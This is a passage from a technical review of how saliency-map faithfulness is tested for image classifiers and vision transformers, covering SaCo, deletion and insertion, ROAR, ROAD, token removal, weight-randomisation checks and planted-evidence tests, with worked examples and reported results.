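A random map would get 50%, so a raw attention map is only a little better than chance. Rollout adds only about three percentage points, and gradients add about ten to either method. This agrees with Chefer and colleagues' removal tests, in which a gradient-weighted map of the last layer alone beat rollout through all twelve layers. The agreement is useful because this test removes groups separately, and the two kinds of test have different weaknesses.

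With ten pixel groups on ImageNet, even the best of the ten methods gets more than a quarter of the total wrong, so people who compare shades on a heat map, as most do, will often be misled.

### How the number of groups changes the result

The scores also depend on *K*, the number of groups. Each group contains about 39 patches' worth of pixels when *K* is 5 and about 10 when *K* is 20. The table gives some of Wu and colleagues' ImageNet results.

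| Method | 5 groups | 10 groups | 20 groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | 0.32 | 0.18 | 0.14 |
| Rollout | 0.34 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.18 |
| ATTCAT | 0.32 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Attention from all layers with gradients | 0.60 | 0.46 | 0.37 |

ATTCAT, which combines attention with token features and their gradients, ranks sixth of the ten methods with five groups and second with twenty, almost level with the leader. Raw attention scores twice as high as integrated gradients with five groups but lower with twenty, so it seems to separate large regions better than smaller ones. Wu and colleagues reasonably say that the right number of groups, *K*, depends on the purpose of the evaluation, so a coefficient reported without its *K* is hard to interpret.

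Of the three purely attention-based maps in the table, the one that uses gradients performs best and raw attention performs worst for every *K*. This consistent order is stronger evidence for the finding about gradients than the size of any single score.

### What SaCo leaves untested

SaCo still replaces pixels with a mean value, which can make the image unlike the training data. It replaces only one group at a time, which limits this problem because with ten groups, 90% of the image stays intact.

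Removing groups separately has a cost of its own, because it misses interactions between them. Suppose that either the dog's head or its body is enough for the prediction. Removing either one lowers the confidence by 0.01, while removing the grass lowers it by 0.03. If a map gives the head 6, the body 3 and the grass 1, both pairs that include the grass are in the wrong order, and

$$F = \frac{3 - 5 - 2}{10} = -0.4.$$

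The map scores worse than random on SaCo. It would score well on deletion, because the model's confidence drops sharply once the head and the body are both removed. Both results are valid, but the two tests measure different kinds of influence, so SaCo can't simply replace deletion.

The falls in a pair affect the score only through which one is larger, so the map in the worked example would lose the same 3 points if the first two falls were 0.399 and 0.400. A difference that small could easily be noise.

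SaCo is best understood as a test of ranking that penalises some mistakes more heavily than others. It does not test whether the sizes of the saliency scores are right, because *F* is 1 whenever every pair is in the right order, whatever the scores are. In the earlier toy example, scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1 for patches that add 4, 2 and 1 to a logit would get a perfect coefficient if each patch were a group and the falls had the same order as the contributions.

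Adding a constant to every score, or multiplying every score by a positive number, leaves *F* unchanged. Wu and colleagues wanted multiplication to have no effect because researchers often rescale maps to lie between 0 and 1. They rejected a version based on ratios of saliencies because the ratios could become infinite when a score is close to zero. Since adding a constant can turn negative scores into positive ones without changing *F*, SaCo can't check whether a negative score marks evidence against the class. It also can't check whether the scores add up to the output.

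Squaring the scores does change *F*, even though it leaves the ranking and the model exactly as they were. If every pixel within a group has the same score, squaring turns 6, 3 and 1 into values proportional to 36, 9 and 1. The differences become 27, 35 and 8, and

$$F = \frac{35 + 8 - 27}{70} = 0.23.$$

Taking square roots instead raises the coefficient from 0.40 to 0.51. Whether each transformation raises or lowers the coefficient depends on which pair of groups is wrong. If it were the two lowest groups, squaring would raise the coefficient from 0.60 to 0.77. Someone could therefore improve a method's SaCo score by changing the contrast of its maps, without learning anything new about the model.

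### Later uses of the tests

Šula (2026), in *Faithful Attention Attribution in Vision Transformers for Chest X-Ray Interpretation*, used SaCo alongside pixel flipping, a form of deletion, arguing that the first few removals dominate pixel flipping's cumulative score. Šula grouped whole patches instead of pixels, which suits vision transformers better and avoids scattered holes. The thesis multiplied each patch's weights in Chefer and colleagues' gradient-weighted attention by a gate computed from the model's learned features. Across three datasets, this improved SaCo by 10.5–34.8% and pixel flipping by only 1.8–10.8%.

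The gap between these gains could reflect a real improvement that deletion detects poorly, or it could come partly from how the gate spreads out the scores. *Faithful Attribution in Vision Transformers via Feature-Gradient Gating* (2026), a paper on the same approach, varied the gate's strength on ImageNet.

| Gate strength | SaCo (higher is better) | Pixel flipping (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
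| 2 | 0.340 | 8.149 |
| 5 | 0.384 | 8.139 |
| 10 | 0.409 | 8.305 |
| 20 | 0.426 | 8.515 |

Beyond a gate strength of 5, SaCo kept improving while pixel flipping got worse. This would be expected if greater contrast raises SaCo scores, as in the squaring example, but a stronger gate also changes the order of the patches, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of contrast. The paper used a strength of 5 for ImageNet rather than the setting with the highest SaCo score.

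Chen and Nordling (2026), in *Explaining RhythmFormer*, adapted SaCo to a transformer that estimates a person's pulse from video of their face. Because the model outputs a waveform rather than a class, they replaced the fall in confidence with the average absolute difference between the waveforms before and after removing a group. This measure counts any change as influence, whether it improves or worsens the estimate. They also averaged the saliency within each group instead of summing it, which makes no difference when the groups are equal in size.

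The best of Chen and Nordling's four methods, which corrects rollout for the value vectors and multiplies it by gradients, had a median SaCo coefficient of 0.92. The best ImageNet score with ten groups was half that, but the two aren't comparable. Most of the useful signal in a video of a face comes from skin, so a map may get most pairs right just by separating the face from the background. In one clip with a low coefficient, the scores of all four methods recovered after Chen and Nordling replaced a region containing an artefact. A low SaCo score can therefore come from something odd in the input as well as from a poor map.

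Møller and colleagues use the insertion test as the target for training a second network to produce saliency maps for a fixed classifier. At each training step, they choose a random number *k*, keep the *k* highest-scoring pixels, mask the rest, and adjust the second network so that the classifier's output stays close to the original. Averaged over all values of *k*, this maximises the insertion area. The trained network produces a map in a single pass, and on average its maps score better than those of other methods on insertion and deletion.

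Training a network for high insertion area is sensible if that is the goal, and Møller and colleagues openly assume that it is. But a high insertion area is then no longer independent evidence that the maps are faithful. The network could also learn to exploit weaknesses in the test, for example by choosing pixels whose outline suggests the class, like the oval that passes for a balloon. Møller and colleagues therefore also evaluated the maps with measures not used in training, including how much a map changes when the input changes slightly, and report that the maps did well.

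## What replaces a removed patch, and how that changes the result

A deletion test has to fill each patch it removes with something else. The model then loses the evidence in that patch and also receives an out-of-distribution input, an image unlike those it was trained on. Either change can lower its confidence.

In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour. The accuracy of ResNet-50, a convolutional network, fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. But a new ResNet-50 trained on images damaged in the same way reached 63.53%. The remaining tenth of the pixels still held most of the information needed to classify the images, so most of the original model's drop in accuracy came from the images' unfamiliar appearance.

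### When the holes look like something

Painting over patches can also push a model towards particular wrong answers. Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, blacked out parts of a photograph of a flatworm, and ResNet-50 called it a crossword puzzle, a jigsaw puzzle or a cliff dwelling, depending on which patches were black. Across ImageNet, blacking out a random half of each image shifted predictions towards a few classes such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton. Predictions changed quickly even when Jain and colleagues removed the least salient patches first.

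This bias can make a removal test useless. Jain and colleagues tested maps from LIME, which scores regions of an image by painting over them and recording the model's output. They removed the top-scoring regions according to four maps: ResNet-50's own, one from a second copy of the network, one from a vision transformer and a random one. All four changed ResNet-50's predictions at about the same rate. LIME's maps also depended on the fill colour. When it was varied among eight colours, the maps for ResNet-50 agreed with each other hardly more than random maps would.

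### Retraining after removal

Hooker and colleagues addressed this problem with a test called ROAR (remove and retrain). They computed a saliency map for every training and test image and replaced the highest-scoring 10% of pixels with the average colour. They then trained a new model from scratch on the altered training images and measured its accuracy on the altered test images. They repeated this at 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%, with five training runs at each level. Because the new model is trained on images containing the flat colour, it can learn to ignore it, so a fall in accuracy should reflect lost information.

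The first test of this idea used artificial data with 16 features, of which only four were informative. The features were ranked in the worst possible order, with the uninformative ones at the top. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly as top-ranked features were removed, as if the ranking were good. With retraining, accuracy stayed level until 75% of the features were gone and only informative ones were left to remove.

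In ROAR tests on three collections of photographs, plain gradients, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation did worse than random maps at every level of removal. They also did no better than an edge detector that doesn't use the model. Without retraining, all three had appeared to work. Two other methods, SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, did far better than random. Both compute a map for each of 15 noisy copies of the image. SmoothGrad-Squared then averages the squared scores, while VarGrad takes the variance of the scores. Averaging the scores without squaring them did no better than random.

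### What retraining fails to measure

ROAR tests a different model from the one that produced the maps. Suppose the original model recognises "ping-pong ball" from the players. A faithful map highlights the players, so ROAR removes them, but the retrained model can learn to recognise the ball instead. Its accuracy then hardly falls, and the faithful map scores poorly. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that redundant information can make a good ranking score poorly, but argue that when accuracy falls, the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original model.

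Even that inference can fail, because ROAR rewards maps for finding information about the class in the data, whether or not a particular model uses it. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2023) gives an example with two pixels in which only the first determines the class. A map that always ranks the first pixel highest, whatever the model does, gets a better ROAR score than one whose ranking depends on which pixel the model uses.

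The shape of the removed area can also reveal the class. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with a model that decides whether an object is on the left or the right. A good map highlights the object, so ROAR greys out the left side in one class and the right side in the other. The retrained model can identify the class from the position of the grey area, so its accuracy stays high.

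Masks made from saliency maps contain a lot of information about the class. Rong and colleagues trained a network on only these black-and-white masks for the ten-class CIFAR-10 images, and it reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for a network trained on the full images. This may partly explain why some methods did worse than random in ROAR, since a random mask contains no information about the class.

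Such a leak keeps accuracy high, which makes a map look bad when the highest-scoring pixels are removed first and good when the lowest-scoring pixels are removed first. A smoothed version of integrated gradients was the worst of four related methods in the first test and the best in the second. Across eight methods, the rankings from the two tests had a rank correlation of −0.01.

### Filling holes from their surroundings

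Rong and colleagues proposed ROAD (remove and debias), which makes the removed pixels hard to spot. It assumes that each missing pixel is a weighted average of its eight neighbours, with the four direct neighbours counting twice as much as the four diagonal ones:

$$x = \frac{1}{6}\sum_{\text{direct}} x_n + \frac{1}{12}\sum_{\text{diagonal}} x_n.$$

If a missing pixel's four direct neighbours have brightness 60, 60, 90 and 90, and its four diagonal neighbours have the same values, the direct neighbours contribute 50 and the diagonal ones 25, so the pixel gets 75. When neighbouring pixels are missing too, their values are unknowns, and ROAD solves the equations for all the missing pixels together. It then adds a little noise so that a model can't detect the filled pixels by their exact averages.

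This raised the correlation between the two removal orders from −0.01 to 0.61 with retraining, and from 0.01 to 0.58 without it. Rong and colleagues suggest that information leaking through the mask caused much of the original disagreement. But a model that isn't retrained cannot learn what a mask's shape means, and its two rankings had disagreed just as much, so unnatural images must also have been an important cause.

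ROAD also makes retraining largely unnecessary. With interpolated pixels, the rankings with and without retraining had a correlation of 0.84 when the highest-scoring pixels were removed first and 0.94 when the lowest-scoring were removed first. With a fixed fill, the correlations were 0.15 and 0.09. Skipping retraining cut the time to evaluate one method from 3,903 seconds to 33.

More consistent tests aren't necessarily more accurate, because they could share a bias. Song and colleagues found such a bias by blurring saliency maps before testing them. Blurring uses no information about the model, yet it improved the average score in 76 of 81 comparisons with ROAR and 78 of 81 with ROAD.

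Song and colleagues argue that a better score isn't evidence that a map contains more information about the model, since processing a map can't add any. This is correct, but blurring could make a noisy ranking more accurate by averaging out errors between neighbouring pixels, so the improvement alone doesn't prove that the tests are biased.

Their comparison of two kinds of random mask is stronger evidence, because neither kind contains information about the model. They applied ROAR to photographs of 200 bird species and measured the retrained network's accuracy.

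| Share of image removed | 10% | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random single pixels | 75.6% | 71.0% | 62.0% |
| One random rectangle | 65.9% | 28.2% | 5.3% |

The rectangle scores as by far the better explanation under ROAR. ROAD may also give solid shapes higher scores, because interpolation can restore scattered pixels almost perfectly but has few nearby pixels to work from in the middle of a large hole. A map with speckled highlights would then score badly even if every highlighted pixel mattered.

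### Removing the token

A vision transformer processes a set of tokens, each of which already includes its position, so a tester can discard the tokens for the removed patches and run the model on the rest instead of painting over the patches. The tester can also use attention masking, which sets the match scores for a removed token to minus infinity before the softmax. If a row of attention weights was 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, masking the first token changes it to 0, 0.6 and 0.4. Masking a token in every layer has the same effect on the prediction as discarding it, because attention is the only step that moves content between tokens.

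Jain and colleagues found that a small vision transformer often kept its original prediction after they discarded large parts of the image, and that its wrong answers tended to be related to the right one. With some patches missing, for example, it called the flatworm a sea slug. Discarding patches also made the removal test informative: the transformer's predictions changed fastest when patches were removed according to its own LIME map, and next fastest with the map from a second copy of the same network. ResNet-50's map and the random map had little effect.

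They also retrained both networks on images with half the patches missing. This made ResNet-50 much less sensitive to missing patches but hardly changed the transformer's sensitivity, which suggests that missing tokens had not seriously disturbed it before retraining.

Convolutional networks can't use this remedy because they need a complete grid of pixels. Discarding tokens also doesn't hide the shape of the removed area, since the remaining tokens still carry their positions. A model retrained on such images could learn to use that shape, but an unchanged model hasn't been trained to do so.

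Painting over patches is still common, even for transformers. For example, Su and Luo set removed patches to zero when they tested BiCAM in 2026, so its small lead over AGCAM on ImageNet might disappear with a different replacement.

### Four replacements on the same breast scans

Poolpol and colleagues compared painting and masking directly in their September 2026 breast MRI study. They trained the transformer on 792 scans of single breasts to distinguish between no lesion, a benign lesion and a malignant one, and tested saliency maps on 116 others. The network processes each slice of a scan separately, then a second transformer combines them.

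The tests covered last-layer attention, rollout and five methods that use gradients: Grad-CAM, HiResCAM (a variant of Grad-CAM that doesn't average the gradients), Grad-SAM (which weights attention by gradients), gradient-weighted rollout and GMAR (which also weights the attention heads).

The deletion test used four replacements for removed patches. The black fill was 10 standard deviations below the average brightness and the white fill was 10 above, both outside the range of any test scan. The third fill was the lowest brightness in the scan, and the fourth replacement was attention masking. The table gives the deletion areas for the class-specific maps, and lower areas are better.

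| Map | Black | White | Scan's minimum | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.409 | 0.476 | 0.512 |
| Gradient-weighted rollout | 0.346 | 0.342 | 0.327 | 0.336 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.332 | 0.323 | 0.336 |
| Grad-SAM | 0.352 | 0.373 | 0.377 | 0.412 |
| GMAR | 0.355 | 0.369 | 0.376 | 0.412 or 0.445 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.383 | 0.388 | 0.417 |

GMAR has two values for attention masking because the paper gives different figures in different places.

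The best map beats the random one by only 0.009 with black patches but by 0.176 with attention masking. Someone who used only black patches would conclude that HiResCAM is no better than random, although it is clearly better with masking. Filling the patches with the scan's own minimum value gives a gap of 0.153, nearly as large as with masking. Much of the problem with black patches therefore seems to come from using values that are impossible in a scan, and a realistic fill avoids most of it.

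In Poolpol and colleagues' results, Grad-CAM and gradient-weighted rollout take the top two places with every replacement, and their confidence intervals overlap each time. The replacement mostly changes how much the methods differ from random. The paper concludes that the ranking of methods depends strongly on the replacement, which is a stronger claim than these results support.

Their second finding is about how gradient maps compare with attention maps. Deletion tracks the model's confidence in one class, so it favours maps made for that class. To remove this advantage, Poolpol and colleagues made class-agnostic versions of the gradient methods by using the absolute values of the gradients and averaging each method's maps over the three classes. The table gives deletion areas with attention masking.

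| Method | Class-specific | Class-agnostic |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.336 | 0.475 |
| Gradient-weighted rollout | 0.336 | 0.409 |
| HiResCAM | 0.417 | 0.421 |
| Grad-SAM | 0.412 | 0.403 |
| Last-layer attention | – | 0.407 |
| Rollout | – | 0.413 |

The large lead of the two best gradient methods disappears, and Grad-CAM falls well behind plain attention. Gradients may therefore help mainly by identifying what matters to one class, rather than by finding important patches in general. But that is a real and fair advantage for someone who wants to know why the model predicted "malignant". The conversion is also crude, because using absolute values counts evidence against a class the same as evidence for it. This could account for some of Grad-CAM's decline.

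The study covers one task and one model, whose accuracy was only 0.57. Poolpol and colleagues rightly point out that a map can be faithful to a poor model. But when a model's confidence is often low, removing a patch can't reduce it as much, so the methods could differ more or rank differently on a stronger model.

### Training a map to pass the test

If the replacement can change a test's result so much, a method trained on the test may learn about the replacement as well as the model. In *Learn to Rank*, Schinagl, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues (2026) train a network to produce maps, as Møller and colleagues did, but aim for good deletion scores as well as good insertion scores. Their method, amortized hybrid attribution (AHA), must be trained separately for each classifier, but then produces a map in 0.016 seconds.

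The main obstacle is that a small change to a score usually leaves the order of the scores as it was, so it has no effect on the area and gives the network nothing to learn from. Schinagl and colleagues therefore replace strict ranks with partial ones. For each region's score $a_i$ and each rank's target score $p_j$, they compute

$$L_{ij} = -(a_i - p_j)^2,$$

add random noise and divide by a temperature $\tau$. They turn the results into positive numbers with the exponential function and rescale the rows and columns until each sums to one. Entry *ij* then gives the share of rank *j* that belongs to region *i*.

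With two regions, target scores of 1 and 0.5, $\tau = 0.1$ and no noise, a region that leads by 0.5 gets 92% of first place, and one that leads by 0.02 gets 52%. When the insertion test restores the top region, it restores the leader at 92% strength and the other region at 8% in the first case, and at 52% and 48% in the second. A small change in a score now changes the image slightly, so the network can learn from the effect on the classifier.

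Schinagl and colleagues rank square regions instead of pixels during training, vary the size and position of the squares, and penalise isolated peaks in the map. They do this to keep the network from exploiting pixel patterns that the classifier happens to be sensitive to.

On the base vision transformer, AHA had a deletion area of 0.138 and an insertion area of 0.611, averaged over black, grey and blurred fills. Transformer input sampling, Englebert and colleagues' method of discarding sets of tokens, scored 0.142 and 0.638. Three further training steps on each test image improved AHA's scores to 0.122 and 0.649.

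The fill also changes AHA's insertion area, which was 0.569 with black and 0.666 with blur for the same maps. A slower method that searches for the best order of patches in each image had the same average insertion area as AHA, but did better with black (0.577) and worse with blur (0.656).

Schinagl and colleagues also tested AHA with ROAD, which it was not trained on. On 5,000 images, AHA's insertion area minus its deletion area was 0.716, compared with 0.565 for transformer input sampling. Their ROAD scores on the same images were 0.555 and 0.543. AHA still came first, but its lead fell from 0.151 to 0.012, which suggests that most of the original lead was specific to the tests used in training.

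AHA's maps follow the outlines of objects closely, but those outlines may come from DINOv3, a separate vision model that the map-drawing network is built on. The close match therefore isn't good evidence that the classifier follows object outlines.

### The same output by another route

In *Beyond Output Faithfulness*, Zhang and McMillan (2025) ask whether a masked image can produce the right output through a different part of the network, which they call pathway rerouting. To provoke it, they optimised a map for each image to maximise its insertion score, without safeguards like those of Schinagl and colleagues.

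The resulting maps were fragmented and noisy, but they scored 0.729 on VGG-16 and 0.849 on ResNet-50. The best existing method scored 0.487 and 0.566. Their deletion areas were worse than those of every other method on ImageNet, but their insertion scores were high enough that they would still have ranked first after subtracting the deletion area.

Zhang and McMillan then started from an all-black picture and optimised a mask that mixed it with a fill of another colour, so that the model would predict a requested class. This worked for 97.1% of the classes they tried on ResNet-50 and 99.5% on DeiT-Small, a vision transformer. The picture contained no evidence for any class, so the pattern of the mask must have produced the prediction.

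To measure rerouting in convolutional networks, they find the channels that supported the prediction on the original image. In the network's last block of features, they set one channel at a time to zero, always choosing the one that lowers the class's probability most, until the probability has halved. They then repeat the insertion test with those channels still at zero. If $A$ is the normal insertion area and $A_{-S}$ the area without the channels, the measure is

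$$\rho = \frac{A_{-S}}{A}.$$

If the area falls from 0.60 to 0.24, $\rho$ is 0.4, so 40% of the score remains. A high $\rho$ means the map's score depends little on the channels behind the original prediction.

| Map | $\rho$, VGG-16 | $\rho$, ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.388 | 0.433 |
| RISE | 0.357 | 0.382 |
| Optimised for insertion | 0.793 | 0.822 |
| Optimised with ClipGrad | 0.360 | 0.422 |

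Removing the same number of random channels from VGG-16 left the scores almost unchanged, so the choice of channels matters. A high $\rho$ could still come from channels that normally support the class, because the procedure stops once the probability has halved, and the optimised image might activate the remaining ones more strongly. But when Zhang and McMillan continued removing channels until only a quarter of the probability remained, $\rho$ on VGG-16 was still 0.726 for the optimised maps and below 0.28 for all the others.

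ClipGrad, the proposed remedy, blocks any optimisation step that would push a unit inside the network further from its value on the original image. The strictest version reduced success on the black picture to 0.1% on both ResNet-50 and DeiT-Small. It still had insertion areas of 0.512 and 0.590 on the two convolutional networks, slightly above the best existing method. A high insertion score is therefore possible without rerouting, but the score alone can't show whether a map relied on it.

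The evidence for transformers is less clear. On DeiT-Small, Zhang and McMillan masked the supporting patch tokens instead of channels, and $\rho$ was 0.453 for the optimised maps. AttnLRP, which wasn't optimised for insertion, scored slightly higher, at 0.467. So $\rho$ can't be used to identify rerouting on this model, and the evidence for rerouting is mainly the black picture and how far the activations moved from their original values.

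Zhang and McMillan demonstrated the problem only with black, blurred and solid-colour fills, and they suggest that ROAD's interpolation might limit it. Discarding tokens would remove the fill, so the optimiser could not draw with it, but it could still search for a misleading set of patches to keep.

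## Tests with a known answer: randomised weights, planted evidence and synthetic images

Removal tests have to account for a model's reaction to a damaged image. Researchers can avoid this by using tests where they already know part of the answer. They can randomise the model's weights, which should change any map of what it learned, or they can build a model or an image in which only certain parts can affect the prediction.

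### Scrambling the model

An edge detector outlines the objects in a photograph without using a classifier, and its output can look much like a saliency map. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues therefore tested whether saliency maps change when the model changes, in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018).

The first test replaced the network's learned weights with random ones, starting with the final classifier and working down until the whole network was random, and compared the new maps with the originals after each step. The second test shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a new network until it had memorised more than 95% of the shuffled labels. Such a network classifies new images no better than chance, so its maps shouldn't resemble those of a network trained on the correct labels.

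The tests used Inception v3, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet, and small networks trained on handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed. Guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the guided backpropagation map by the Grad-CAM map, failed because their maps hardly changed however much of the network was random. When a network was trained on shuffled labels, guided backpropagation still gave positive scores to most of a handwritten digit.

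For integrated gradients and for gradient times input, the result depends on whether the comparison keeps the signs of the scores. Take four pixels with brightness 0, 0, 8 and 9. If the trained model's derivatives are 3, −2, 2 and −1, and the scrambled model's are −1, 4, −1 and 2, then multiplying brightness by derivative gives

$$(0,\ 0,\ 16,\ -9) \qquad \text{and} \qquad (0,\ 0,\ -8,\ 18).$$

A heat map that shows only the size of each score highlights the last two pixels in both cases, because they are the only bright ones. When the signs are shown, the two maps contradict each other. Adebayo and colleagues scrambled Inception v3 layer by layer, starting from the top. The signed rank correlation fell to zero almost as soon as they began, but a person could still make out the bird in the maps after several more steps.

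They traced the edges in such maps to the design of convolutional networks. In a network with one convolutional layer, a pixel's gradient depends on which of the units around it are active. Those units are all in the same state in a uniform area of the image, but their states differ along an edge, so the edge appears in the map even if the weights are random.

### What a failure shows

A map can also stay the same after the weights are randomised because it is right for both networks. A handwritten digit is the only thing in its picture, so a trained network and a random one could both respond mainly to the digit, in which case a good method would highlight it for both. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that the choice of task confounds the test in this way, and that ImageNet photographs with one centred object may have the same problem.

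They designed tasks for which a trained network should use different parts of the image from a random one. For one task, they deleted the bottom half of some digits and trained a network to tell whether a digit was complete. Guided backpropagation now gave clearly different maps for the trained and random networks, reversing the original verdict. The evidence is example maps rather than measured similarities, but one clear case is enough to show that the method does not ignore the weights altogether. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) reaches the same conclusion, that a failure is specific to a particular combination of method, network and task.

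Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, object to using the test to rank methods. They compared it with a removal test that blurred the highest-scoring regions of ImageNet photographs. Guided backpropagation and several versions of relevance propagation did badly when the weights were scrambled, yet they clearly beat plain gradients and integrated gradients on the removal test. (ROAR, which retrains the model after removal, had rated guided backpropagation worse than random, so its standing is still uncertain.)

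Part of the explanation is the way the test measures similarity. A common choice is the structural similarity index, which compares two maps window by window and includes the factor

$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB} + C}{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 + C},$$

where $\sigma_{AB}$ is the covariance of maps *A* and *B* in the window, $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are their variances and $C$ is a small constant. Two maps of independent noise have a covariance near zero, so their similarity is close to zero, which the test counts as the best possible result. Gradients in deep networks are noisy, and some of their success may come from that.

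The other part is that a scrambled network still contains a lot of the original. If the lower layers don't respond to a patch of lake, no classifier on top of them can respond to it, so a faithful map should leave the lake dark before and after scrambling. Strong activations also tend to stay influential. Suppose two equally large groups of units feed another unit through random weights, and one group is five times as active. If the more active group's contribution is positive, the other group has about a 6% chance of exceeding it, by Binder and colleagues' theorem.

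Skip connections preserve even more of the signal when a layer is randomised. When Binder and colleagues randomised one layer near the top of ResNet-34, the scores of the thousand classes remained strongly correlated with the originals, because most of the signal bypassed that layer. The relevance map barely changed, which was correct, since a completely different map would have misrepresented the network.

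Binder and colleagues recommend treating the test as pass or fail. Later versions are meant to reduce the noise problem. Hedström and colleagues (2024) average the results over noisy copies of the image, according to *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of evaluation methods. Another version, which *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI* (2025) applies to satellite and aerial images, measures how much more complex a map becomes when the whole network is randomised. A map of pure noise should gain little complexity, since it is about as disorderly before the network is randomised.

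### Why passing isn't enough

Passing the randomised-weights test shows that a map depends on the model's weights, but not that it ranks patches correctly. If a method passes, so does a version that reverses the order of its scores and gives the most important patch the lowest score, because reversing both maps leaves the rank correlation between them unchanged.

A faithful saliency method must respond to changes in what drives the output, so it has to pass weight-randomisation tests over a suitable range of networks and tasks. A single failure justifies rejecting the method only if randomising the weights changed which parts of the image mattered.

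### Randomisation on vision transformers

Most repetitions of the randomisation test on vision transformers come from papers that propose a new method and test only that method. *Dynamic Accumulated Attention Map for Interpreting Evolution of Decision-Making in Vision Transformer* (2025) scrambled the linear layers in the attention steps of DeiT-Small from the top down. Its maps lost their structure, but the paper shows this only in pictures, so readers have to judge the change by eye. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) measured low correlations for HiT, a transformer designed to be interpretable. Nishankar and colleagues also report that HiLRP passes the test.

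Tomczyk and colleagues give the clearest figures, for the model that scores bird parts separately. When they replaced the learned vectors that represent each class with random ones, accuracy on bird photographs fell from 92.0% to 1.5%, and the rank correlation between the old and new part scores was 0.00. This result was close to guaranteed, because the part scores are the terms of the prediction itself (they add up to the class score to within 0.000015), so randomising the class vectors also scrambles the part scores.

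Plain attention maps have a different problem. They don't use the final classifier, the last feed-forward network or the last layer's values, so randomising any of these makes the predictions worthless but leaves the map unchanged. An attention map therefore necessarily fails the first step of the test and can change much only at later steps.

Eigen-CAM, a convolutional method with the same property, shows how this can mislead. It takes the main pattern in a network's feature maps and never uses the class scores. In *SVD-Fusion CAM*, Shahbodaghkhan, Amirmazlaghani and colleagues (2026) tested it and other methods by scrambling a network that classifies brain tumours on MRI scans. When they first scrambled the classifier, the rank correlation between Eigen-CAM's new and original maps was 1.000, and they concluded that the maps are largely determined by image structure rather than by what the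 model learned. But when they then scrambled the feature layers, the correlation fell to 0.54 and then 0.39, which shows that Eigen-CAM does depend on learned features. Its maps are unconnected to the choice of class, as are attention maps and rollout.

A simpler, direct test of that connection leaves the model intact and compares the map for the predicted class with the map for another, randomly chosen class. A class-agnostic method gives two identical maps, which is the worst possible result.

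### Planting the evidence

Randomising a model's weights shows only whether the saliency map changes. To check whether the map highlights the regions that drive the prediction, a researcher needs to know which regions those are.

In 2022, Zhou and colleagues proposed a way to plant evidence that a network must use to beat chance. Suppose a dataset has two equally common classes. The researcher reassigns the labels at random, so that nothing in the original pictures predicts them, then adds a small watermark to every picture in one class. A network that ignores the watermark gets 50% of new pictures right. If a network gets 98%, it must be using the watermark, and a faithful map should highlight it. As a baseline, a random map puts about 5% of its total score on a watermark that covers 5% of the picture. They used this method to test saliency maps for images and attention weights for text,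 and found several failures in both.

In this example, the absence of the watermark identifies the other class, and it is unclear which part of the image a map should highlight to show that something is missing. Giving each class its own mark avoids this problem. Planted marks are also simple and strong, so a method that finds a watermark could still miss the faint, scattered evidence that a network uses to tell two dog breeds apart. The hospital tags that Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues planted in X-rays are more realistic, but they are still compact marks.

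Yona and Greenfeld used more natural content. They split ten ImageNet classes into two groups of five and placed one picture from each group side by side in random order. The label was always the class from the first group, so a picture of an espresso beside a baboon was labelled "espresso". They trained a small ResNet to 77% accuracy. In their examples, plain gradients and guided backpropagation both highlighted only the espresso for the trained network, but highlighted both pictures for a random network and for one without the extra training.

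Training makes the baboon useless for finding the label, but it can't guarantee that the network ignores it, especially since the network is wrong on 23% of the pictures. Rao and colleagues removed this uncertainty in 2022 by altering the network. They adapted an existing test that arranges photographs of different classes in a grid and measures what share of a class's map falls on that class's photograph. With four photographs, a random map gets 25%. In an ordinary network, every photograph can affect every class score, so a highlight on the wrong photograph may be correct. Rao and colleagues processed each photograph separately and connected each class score to just one of them, so any highlight outside that photograph is certainly an error.

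A small calculation shows how a reasonable method can make that error. Suppose a channel has the value 2 in the connected photograph and 3 in a disconnected one. The derivative of the class score is 1 at the first position and 0 at the second. Grad-CAM averages the derivatives to get a weight of 0.5, and multiplies both values by it:

$$0.5 \times 2 = 1.0 \qquad \text{and} \qquad 0.5 \times 3 = 1.5.$$

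The photograph that can't affect the output gets the higher score. HiResCAM, which multiplies each value by its own derivative, gives the connected photograph 2 and the disconnected one 0. Plain gradients and integrated gradients are also exactly zero on the disconnected photograph. These zeros are little evidence that the methods are accurate elsewhere, because the test has no known answer for which parts of the connected photograph matter, and a map could highlight the sky there instead of the bird.

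For attention-based maps, the result would depend on how the researcher cut the connection. If a mask keeps all other tokens from attending to a patch, its attention weights are zero and rollout correctly gives it a score of zero. A fairer test of what attention maps leave out is to replace the patch's keys and values in every layer with constants. The patch's pixels then can't affect the class score, but the class token still gives the patch a positive weight, so both the attention map and rollout would show it as important.

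### Images built from removable parts

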